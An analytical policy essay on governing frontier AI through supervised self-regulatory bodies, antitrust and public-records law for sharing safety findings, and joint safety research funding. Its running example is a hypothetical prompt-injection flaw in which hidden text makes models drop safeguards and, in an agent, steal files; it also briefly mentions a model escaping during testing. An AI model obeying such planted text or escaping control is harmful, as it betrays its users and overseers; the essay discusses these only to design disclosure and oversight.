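| All 12 independent governors, none from industry | 12 | 10 | Passes |
| 11 independent governors, none from industry | 11 | 11 | Fails |
| All the independent governors, with two of their seats empty, and none from industry | 10 | 10 | Fails |

The independent governors therefore hold a narrow majority. A united industry bloc needs the support of only one of them to block a rule and two to pass one of its own.

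Vacant independent seats matter as much as persuasion because they could give industry a majority on the board. In Thomas's design, a committee with an independent majority nominates new independent governors, and each nominee needs majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. This is meant to find people both sides respect, and it does stop the industry from installing its friends, but it also lets any five of the ten industry governors keep a seat empty. With five-year terms, two or three of the twelve independent seats would come up each year, so a bloc that rejected every nominee could bring industry to a tie within a year and a 10–9 majority soon after. The statute could prevent this by keeping outgoing governors in office until their successors take over.

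If the rule failed, the supervisor could still demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the board refused, whereas a FERC-style supervisor could only ask again.

The board would also hear appeals from developers that had failed an examination. Ten of its members would come from the industry, so competitors could end up reading the file on an unreleased model. It would be safer for only independent governors to hear appeals. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. They recommend deciding in advance which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified.

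### A charge on computing

Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI computing and the body employs 200 people at $1 million each. A charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to pay them but not to cover the computing for the tests. A developer that bought a tenth of the computing would bear $20 million of the charge.

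A charge on computing is better than dues because a developer that dislikes a finding can't stop paying unless it stops buying computing. The charge also reaches foreign models that run in American data centers. But it dilutes the developers' influence less than it seems to, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest sellers of computing and also develop AI models. They would pay much of the money and have an incentive to lobby for the minimum rate. The statute would also have to put a price on computing that a company uses itself, or Google could train models on its own chips without contributing.

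### What the Constitution allows

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand government power to private parties without government control. An SRO's rules therefore cannot bind members until the agency approves them. Some courts have gone further and suggested that the agency must also be able to change the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new self-regulatory body for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than accept or reject its rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to modify them. This is another reason to model the agency's powers on the SEC's rather than FERC's.

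A self-regulatory body's enforcement powers are also limited. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that wanted to suspend a dangerous model immediately would face the same objection. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor enforce the rules alongside the SRO, and reserve major suspensions and large fines for the supervisor. This would help in an emergency only if officials who can sign an order were available at any hour.

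The other limit is that the supervisor may not be independent of the president. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute protected commissioners from dismissal without cause. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. An agency's formal independence is then no longer a reason to choose it as supervisor. The SRO's board becomes the main protection from politics, because its members work for a private nonprofit and only the board can remove them.

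How the body's governors are chosen has legal consequences. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that members of the accounting oversight board, whom the SEC appoints, were government officers, and it struck down limits on removing them. Thomas avoids giving the supervisor that appointment power. The supervisor could veto a candidate chosen by the body's own board but would not have to confirm anyone.

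The two limits conflict. Courts require a strong supervisor because the board is private, and the supervisor answers to the President because of *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president who wanted no new rules could not dismiss any governor, but could have the supervisor reject every rule, or veto nominees until the industry governors had a majority. Thomas's requirements for reasons and court review would slow the rejection of rules, but they don't cover vetoes of nominees. I would extend them to those vetoes.

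### Letting developers opt in

A less coercive approach is to reward developers that accept oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several competing private certifiers. Each would publish safety standards and audit its clients once a year. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing its models. The immunity would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing.

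Competition could drive certifiers to be lenient, so Ball adds a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a certifier has been negligent, it can revoke the certifier's license, and every client loses its immunity. A careful developer then has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

Thomas doubts that this would work, because Ball also wants specialized certifiers for small markets, and a certifier with two or three clients exerts little peer pressure. A single certifier used by all four of the largest developers seems more worrying. Revoking its license would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, so a commission might tolerate a lot before doing that.

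The reward of immunity is also weakest for the most severe harms. A catastrophe could bankrupt a developer with or without immunity, so the threat of being sued over one affects its behavior less than it should. Immunity is worth more for large harms that the developer could survive, but then the victims bear the losses. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit immunity to incidents with under $500 million in property damage. Under that limit, if someone used a certified model to defraud people of $400 million, the victims could not sue the developer.

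*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. One is an industry-led certification body. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its audits and rulings. Committees of developers and security experts would set the standards, government liaisons would attend without a vote, and a public registry would show who was certified. The worst penalty would be publicly losing the certificate.

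| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are informed judgments based on seven case studies and a set of interviews, and they cover only security, which is one part of safety. The burden ratings are the least settled. In a more detailed comparison, Mitch and colleagues rate the burden of industry certification as moderate, the same as that of federal authorization.

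A supervised SRO isn't one of the four options. It would probably rate close to government enforcement on compliance, since membership would be mandatory, while keeping what Mitch and colleagues see as the main advantage of industry leadership: companies take rules more seriously when they helped write them. They found that even NERC, one of their cases, depended on government-authorized powers for enforcement. The AI industry has no such powers, which is also a problem for the planned Standards Authority.

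### FINRA's record and the charge of capture

The obvious objection to any SRO is that the industry will run it for its own benefit, and FINRA's history offers some support for this. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The brokers' association that later became FINRA was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

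Bernard Madoff, who had once chaired Nasdaq, ran a vast fraud at his FINRA member firm until 2008. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers afterward. Critics still complain that FINRA is secretive and that it spends the fines it collects, which gives it a financial interest in punishing people.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public board members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and stop putting the public first. They propose splitting the work so that no AI company's money goes into deciding what counts as safe. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Steele (2026) also draws on financial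 history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* and concludes that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Thomas replies that every form of regulation risks capture, and that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. An SRO would make them argue for their rules in public. Thomas also expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so each would be easier to watch than one broker among 3,000. Rules would do little to shut out new competitors, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing.

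The point about numbers is only partly convincing. Madoff would have found it harder to hide among a dozen firms, but a dozen firms can also easily make informal agreements among themselves, and any one of the largest developers has far more money and political influence than a typical broker. The point about lobbying is stronger, but companies could still lobby the supervisor, Congress and the White House as they do now, while also holding ten seats on the board.

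*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let developers contribute to standards but have the government write them. A new standard could never give the public a smaller margin of safety than the previous one. Government staff would examine every developer at first. Accredited private verifiers could take on some of the work later, but the government would always do a share of it in every area to maintain its expertise.

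This is the better design if the government can hire the examiners. Thomas thinks it can't, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory, but the larger version of the proposed National AI Laboratory would have had about $186,000 per person to cover all its costs, less than a fifth of Thomas's figure for pay alone. The true gap is smaller, because not every examiner needs to be a top engineer.

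Some people prefer private bodies because they distrust the current US government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A supervised SRO would not fully satisfy Gadinis, because a president can now control its supervisor too.

### How it would go wrong

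The most immediate risk is that the unsupervised version becomes permanent. Once the Standards Authority exists, companies can cite it whenever Congress considers a bill, and legislators may decide that the problem is already being handled. If the Authority is a year old and still has no government supervisor, or if its founders have begun to oppose laws that would give it one, it has probably become a substitute for regulation. If a member left without losing any customers, that would show that the Authority's rules have little force.

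A true SRO could publish a respectable first rulebook and then leave it unchanged while its members released several new generations of models. The computing threshold for membership could also become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations may match today's frontier, and its developer would have no duty to join. Existing members might not mind, since they could point to newcomers outside the rules whenever they wanted the rules relaxed. Thomas sensibly puts the supervisor in charge of the threshold, and the supervisor should have to review it every year.

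Capture of the board would be visible in its personnel before it affected any rule. Independent seats would stay empty for months, departing governors would take jobs or consulting contracts with developers, and rules would fail on tied votes or never come to a vote. The body should publish each governor's votes and later employment.

The supervisor can fail by doing too little or too much. A supervisor that approves every rule unchanged for two years and never sets a deadline is probably not reading the rules closely. A politicized one might rewrite a rule soon after a developer's chief executive visits the White House, or delay approval of the body's budget until an unwelcome examination ends. Withdrawing recognition from the SRO is supposed to be the supervisor's strongest sanction, but if there is only one such body, using it would leave nobody to examine the models.

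Enforcement is the easiest part of the body's work for outsiders to check. The body would have only a dozen members, so anyone could count its examinations and sanctions and see which companies received them. If after several years it had punished only its smallest members, and none of the three or four developers with the most capable models, the most likely explanation would be that its staff were afraid of those developers.

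## Making it lawful to share secrets between competitors and the state

All four designs depend on companies sharing information they normally keep secret. Competition law treats private talks among rivals as a warning sign, and public-records law presumes that government files are open, so a company that wants to share a dangerous finding has legal as well as commercial reasons to hesitate.

Suppose an engineer at company A discovers that a pattern of text, hidden in an ordinary document, makes A's model drop its safeguards and follow any instructions that come after it. The same pattern works on the public models of companies B and C. A wants to report this to a shared safety institution, which would warn B and C, inform a federal agency and eventually tell the public.

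### Company A tells the institution

The engineer may already have broken a contract, because AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by agreeing to let each other test their public models. An institution's founding agreement could give every member permission to test the others' models.

Trade-secret law protects A's finding only while A takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A should therefore send it under a written agreement that names who may read it and what they may do with it. The agreement would not stop a court from ordering the institution to produce the file in a lawsuit, although a judge can restrict who sees the file.

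The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It doesn't cover the files of a private consortium or self-regulatory body, and it usually doesn't cover a research center contractor's files until the sponsoring agency obtains or controls them. A government corporation's files are open to requests unless an exemption applies.

### Company B hears from a rival

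The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their damages.

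Felstead (2025) shows in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that talks about safety can unintentionally drift into forbidden subjects. Two developers might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can keep paying for safety research. They might also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. Even without an agreement, an engineer who examines a rival's unreleased model can learn enough about its abilities and launch date to weaken competition between the two companies.

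A warning about a flaw needs none of this. Company A can send the text pattern, the conditions under which it works and any fix, and leave out launch dates, prices and customers. The warning should go to a security team at Company B that does not decide when products ship. Felstead thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a court challenge.

The antitrust risk rises when the companies discuss what to do about the flaw. B can decide by itself to postpone a launch until it has a fix without breaking antitrust law, because it has made no agreement. But if A and B promise each other that neither will launch until both have a fix, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output.

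Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
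| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses by all | Still risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defense |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement.

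The institution can therefore warn every member, but it should not arrange a joint delay. If a delay is necessary, an agency with legal authority should order it. A supervised self-regulatory body has a considerable advantage here, because a member that obeys a binding, government-approved rule is in a much safer legal position than one that keeps a promise to its competitors.

### Four ways to reduce the antitrust risk

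The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to companies that make or carry out a contract for joint research, testing or production. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a winning plaintiff can collect only actual damages. A contract among members to look for flaws and exchange the results would probably qualify, but an informal call between two engineers might not. The act excludes agreements about marketing or distributing the members' products, so it offers little help with a joint delay. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

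The second route is a business review, in which companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can answer that it does not intend to, that it will, or that it declines to decide. Even an answer that it does not intend to sue is only a statement of its present intentions. By late 2025 frontier developers had apparently not requested a review, and Felstead suggests they may have feared that the department would decline to decide. The request and the reply normally become public, so this route is useless for a flaw that has not been fixed. The founders should instead submit the whole procedure for review before the institution handles its first finding.

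Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take to carry out the agreement. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 to distribute medical supplies during the pandemic. Thomas suggests using one to start a self-regulatory body for AI before Congress acts. The body could write testing guidelines for the Commerce Department's testing center to approve, and federal agencies could buy only from developers that followed them. Section 708 has no expiry date, although much of the Act must be renewed periodically.

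Finally, Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Law Reform Institute drafted one in 2025 that would cover any exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but nobody could collect damages for exchanges the exemption covered.

| Route | Who must act | Useful for sharing a flaw? | Useful for a joint delay? | Who can still sue |
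|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research notification | The companies | Yes, under a contract | No | Anyone, for actual damages only |
| Business review | Justice Department | Yes, if sought in advance | Only if the department is willing | Anyone, including the department if it changes its mind |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President's delegate and Attorney General | Yes | Possibly | Plaintiffs can try, but participants have a defense |
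| Law Reform Institute's exemption | Congress | Yes | Doubtful, since it covers information and assistance | The two federal agencies, to stop the conduct |

Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be easier to get than a statute. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to presume that cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity is lawful, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked for more certainty about joint safety testing.

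Reviving the old guidelines would not be enough. They presumed joint research lawful if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. If there are six frontier developers, three could have worked together under that rule, but an institution that included all six could not have relied on it. Guidance also leaves private plaintiffs free to sue.

It is hard to tell how much antitrust law deters companies from working together on safety. An article in Lawfare in March 2026 argued that fear of enforcement is enough to discourage cautious companies. Its main example, which the International Center for Law & Economics repeated, is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. But rivals have an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models from each other, and antitrust law did not stop the Frontier Model Forum's members from signing an agreement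 that year to share information about vulnerabilities. Miller, a lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* than the arguments about a waiver imply.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Those arguments began on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. He conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would not have to take part in the talks but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety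 requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

Both were right about part of the problem. Amodei's first step was for each developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access, which a company can do alone. The later step, a limit on the rate of progress, would be an agreement among competitors on how quickly their products improve.

On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in San Francisco. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed in public to slow AI development (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The subscribers also allege that a working group of company representatives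 had met regularly since July. They claim that they are paying the same price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not appeared yet, which seriously weakens a claim for damages. The companies can also argue that agreeing with an essay does not commit them to anything. But few antitrust plaintiffs can quote rival chief executives endorsing the same restraint on the same day. If ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million in the judgment, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from a single defendant.

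*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object if each company slows down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, and the Supreme Court has long protected competitors that lobby the government together.

By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies. Responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23. The case shows the limit of any informal waiver from the White House, which could promise that the government wouldn't sue but not that subscribers wouldn't.

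The administration was not inclined to make even that promise. On September 15 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as an attempt to shield themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the anti-monopoly side, similarly called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Congress had shown more interest. Earlier in the year senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to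 add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts of varied politics whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One wanted prompt answers to requests for business reviews, and warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought an exemption might be necessary for explicit coordination. A third doubted that developers have the right incentives and preferred regulation in advance.

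One respondent raised the most important objection, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. If that reasoning applies to AI, developers could lose a case about a joint slowdown even under the rule of reason, because the court would not consider the catastrophe they were trying to avoid. A company that shares information about a flaw has a stronger defense, since it can argue that the exchange gives customers better products.

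The Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers are weak evidence about an exemption for warnings. A narrow exemption that covers warnings but not release dates or prices would meet most of the panel's objections. Limits on the pace of AI development are better left to a regulator, which can impose them without asking rivals to trust each other and can explain its reasons in public.

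### The agency receives a copy

The institution now sends the finding to the Commerce Department's AI testing center, where anyone can request it under FOIA. FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone outside government. Until 2019, this protection depended heavily on whether the company had been forced to hand over the information.

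The leading case on voluntary submissions concerned INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the full federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold them. The court held that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO had shared the reports with its member utilities, but the court did not count that as public release. An AI institution that warns its members under confidentiality agreements could rely on the same reasoning.

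Courts kept an older test for information that an agency had required. To withhold it, officials generally had to show that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019, in a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It left open whether that promise is always necessary, so the institution should get one in writing before it sends anything.

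This decision weakens a common argument for keeping AI reporting voluntary. Before 2019, a company could fairly complain that the public could obtain a mandatory report more easily than a voluntary one. Now a mandatory report can receive much the same protection, provided the agency promises confidentiality.

Exemption 4 covers information that the agency obtained from someone else, so it may not cover what the testing center's own staff learn by testing the flaw in the example. A cooperative research agreement fills much of this gap, because it allows a federal laboratory to withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years.

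Agencies normally notify the company that submitted a document before releasing it, which gives the company a chance to object or sue. If Company A or the institution submits a document describing a weakness in Company B's model, B may not get that notice. The institution's agreement with the testing center should entitle B to the same notice.

A 2016 amendment to FOIA also requires an agency to foresee harm from releasing a record before it withholds it, and FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. A congressional committee could therefore ask for the full finding even if the public could not see it.

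### Shared cybersecurity data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would solve several of these problems. When companies exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, the Act exempts the exchange from antitrust law and protects the companies from some lawsuits. The government may not disclose their submissions under public-records laws, and generally may not use them to regulate the companies. Companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

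The act is an unreliable basis for a permanent institution because it expires. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it in November and then extended it to September 30, 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it again, it no longer protects new exchanges, so companies should check its status before they send a finding. If it has lapsed, they can still cite a 2014 joint policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC on sharing cybersecurity information, but it does not bind private plaintiffs.

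Even if the act is in force, it covers AI only in part. It protects information about threats to information systems and the data on them. If the hidden text makes an AI agent steal files, the finding probably qualifies. If the same text makes a chatbot explain how to culture a dangerous virus, no computer system has been attacked in the usual sense, so the protection is doubtful. The engineer may not know on the first day which of these the flaw allows. This uncertainty is the best reason for an exemption written for AI. The Law Reform Institute modeled its draft on the 2015 act.

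### What comes back from the government

The Commerce Department's testing center may learn from an intelligence agency that a hostile state is already using the text pattern. A's finding remains unclassified in A's hands, because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The fact that the hostile state knows about the flaw is classified, and so is how the agency found out.

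To receive such information, a person needs a security clearance and a specific need to know. A company that wants to hold classified material on its premises also needs a facility clearance, which a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor. Investigations often take many months, so the institution would have to start them long before an emergency. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological testing. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so this rule could exclude the people best able to fix the flaw.

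Information about nuclear weapons design is a special case because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it from the moment it exists, even if a private company generated it. If the flaw made a model produce such information, A could break the law by sending the transcript to its own colleagues at the institution. A needs a contact at the Energy Department who can take over the material before anyone forwards it.

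Clearances also give the government power over the institution. Courts rarely second-guess a decision to deny or revoke one. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An institution that depends on a few cleared testers could lose its access to intelligence after one unwelcome report. It would be safer if most of its work needed no clearance and intelligence agencies sent it unclassified versions of their warnings, as they already do for local police and private companies.

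### A neutral clearinghouse

Some people would route findings through a private intermediary that all sides trust. The Frontier Security Institute's *Frequently asked questions* describes the institute as such a body, based in Washington and affiliated with the Center for AI Safety but independently governed. It collects findings from developers that "cannot legally share with one another", tests claims about what their models can do, and analyzes the results for officials.

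Developers can already share many safety findings under existing law, so this overstates the legal obstacle. But using an intermediary still has advantages. A developer may speak more freely to it than to a rival or a regulator, and it can remove release dates and prices before anyone else sees the file. An agency could learn that a flaw affects three of five leading models without being told which three, though with so few companies officials could often guess.

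An unlawful agreement between competitors remains unlawful when they make it through an intermediary. In a 1939 case, a theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking each to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight, and the distributors imposed most of the restrictions. The Supreme Court inferred that they had conspired with each other, although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it. A clearinghouse that asked every developer to postpone its next model could create the same pattern. It should send technical facts and let each recipient decide what to do.

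A private clearinghouse also has no general immunity from subpoenas, and whatever it passes to an agency becomes a government record. Its neutrality depends on people as well as law. The Center for AI Safety is known for a 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, so a developer that considers such fears exaggerated might doubt the neutrality of its affiliated institute. The institute says it has its own leadership and editorial standards. Its claim to neutrality would be more convincing if it also published its funders and let developers and the government each reject a proposed director.

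### Telling the public

Each protection so far makes it easier to share information with insiders and harder for outsiders to get it, though outsiders may be the people most exposed to the flaw. A hospital that uses B's model to summarize patient records would want to know that a hidden line in a document can take control of the model, and so would a small company building on a model whose developer is not a member of the institution.

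The dissenters in *Critical Mass*, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, objected to making it easier to withhold what companies volunteer. Critics feared that regulators and industry could keep information from the public by arranging for companies to volunteer what the agency might have demanded. The majority answered that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. That reading of the statute is correct, but it means that such an arrangement would be legal. The nuclear industry's record suggests that the worry was reasonable, since NRC staff sometimes dropped public notices because INPO had already warned the utilities privately.

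Secrecy also protects companies that are slow to fix flaws. After vendors ignored private reports for months, many software researchers began giving them a deadline, often 90 days, after which the researchers publish. The deadline works because vendors can usually repair a bug. A flaw in the way a model responds to text may have no complete repair, so publishing the full method after 90 days could help attackers exploit a flaw that remains.

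The institution can warn the public about the flaw without revealing how to exploit it. Within a few days of telling B and C, it could announce that hidden text in documents can take control of some models and advise users to limit what those models may do unsupervised. After 90 days it could name each affected developer and state when that developer was warned and whether its fix passed a new test. It could keep the text pattern secret for longer, reviewing that decision every few months. The developers would have to accept this schedule when they joined, since any of them would have a strong reason to object once a flaw was found in its own model.

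Publication would also reduce the members' antitrust risk. Courts and agencies are more suspicious of exchanges that only competitors can see, and a public record would show that the members shared technical warnings rather than launch plans.

If the institution misses its own deadlines, an employee of A may consider reporting the matter to someone outside it. Federal trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who disclose it to a reporter. Failing to act on a dangerous flaw may not violate any law, in which case an employee who reported it to an official might not be protected either. The founding agreement should name an official outside the institution to whom any member's staff may report a missed deadline, and bar members from punishing those who do.

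## Setting up joint safety research

Competing companies can share safety research more easily than test results or incident reports, because nobody has to act on the research within days and a skeptical engineer can often check it. They still have reason to hold back, since a method that makes one company's model safer may also help a competitor build a better product.

### Which research rivals can share

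*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of joint safety research. Such research may make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use. The paper is about states such as the United States and China, but rival companies face the same risks. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals are best suited to work together on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system.

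The second risk is hard to avoid, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. This technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It is now the main way to make models behave as people intend, but it also makes them more useful, and so more valuable to sell. Sorting research by what it would reveal gives roughly this division:

| Research | What sharing would reveal | Sensible terms |
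|---|---|---|
| Test methods, grading rules and ways to verify claims | Little about any company's models | Publish |
| Theory and small experiments on how models acquire bad habits | Little | Publish |
| Defenses, such as filters for dangerous requests | Weak points that attackers could study | Publish the approach and share the details among developers |
| Test questions about weapons | What the government knows | Keep in a secure laboratory |
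| Experiments on a frontier model during training | How the company trains it | Run them inside the company and share the findings |
| Training methods that make models more reliable | The method, which also improves the product | Leave to each company |

Some projects fit two rows. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training algorithm that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. They will also test whether a change to a core part of language models speeds up training and improves performance. The British institute was right to fund this, because the work needs no company's secrets and could make training safer. In a body run by competitors, though, each member would be tempted to call its own best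 methods too sensitive to share and everyone else's shareable, so someone who works for none of them should decide which methods are shared.

### Who pays

Suppose six companies want tools for detecting hidden goals in AI models. The tools would cost $60 million to build, and all six could then use them. They would be worth $25 million to each company, or $150 million in total, but no company would spend $60 million alone to gain $25 million. If all six split the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and be $15 million better off. However, a company that stayed out while the other five paid $12 million each would gain the full $25 million. Each company therefore waits for the others, and nobody builds the tools.

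Now suppose the government offers to pay half. The companies have to find only $30 million, but that is still more than the tools are worth to any one of them, so each still waits. Matching money makes a difference only at certain values:

| Value of the tools to each company | Without public money | If the government pays half |
|---|---|---|
| Over $60 million | One company would pay for them alone | One company would pay the other half alone, so the public money is unnecessary |
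| $30 million to $60 million | Each waits | One company would pay the other half alone |
| $10 million to $30 million | Each waits | Each still waits |
| $5 million to $10 million | Not worth the cost, even shared | Worth sharing, but each waits |
| Under $5 million | Not worth the cost | Not worth the cost to the companies |

Companies that wait for each other to pay could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all six do. A company that refused would get nothing, so signing would be its best choice whenever the tools were worth more to it than its share of the cost. The government could make such a contract a condition of its funding. Requiring all six signatures would let one company hold up the rest. The founders could require only five, but then each company would hope to be the one that benefits without paying.

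A government can't see how much companies value the tools, and companies gain by understating it. Most of SEMATECH's members said they would not pay more if federal support fell, but paid more when it did. It is safer for the government to ask for the joint contract first and offer public money only if the contract fails.

Withholding the tools from a company that won't pay would be a mistake in safety research, because the company least willing to pay may have the models that most need checking. The institution could instead encourage companies to pay by letting only paying members choose the research topics.

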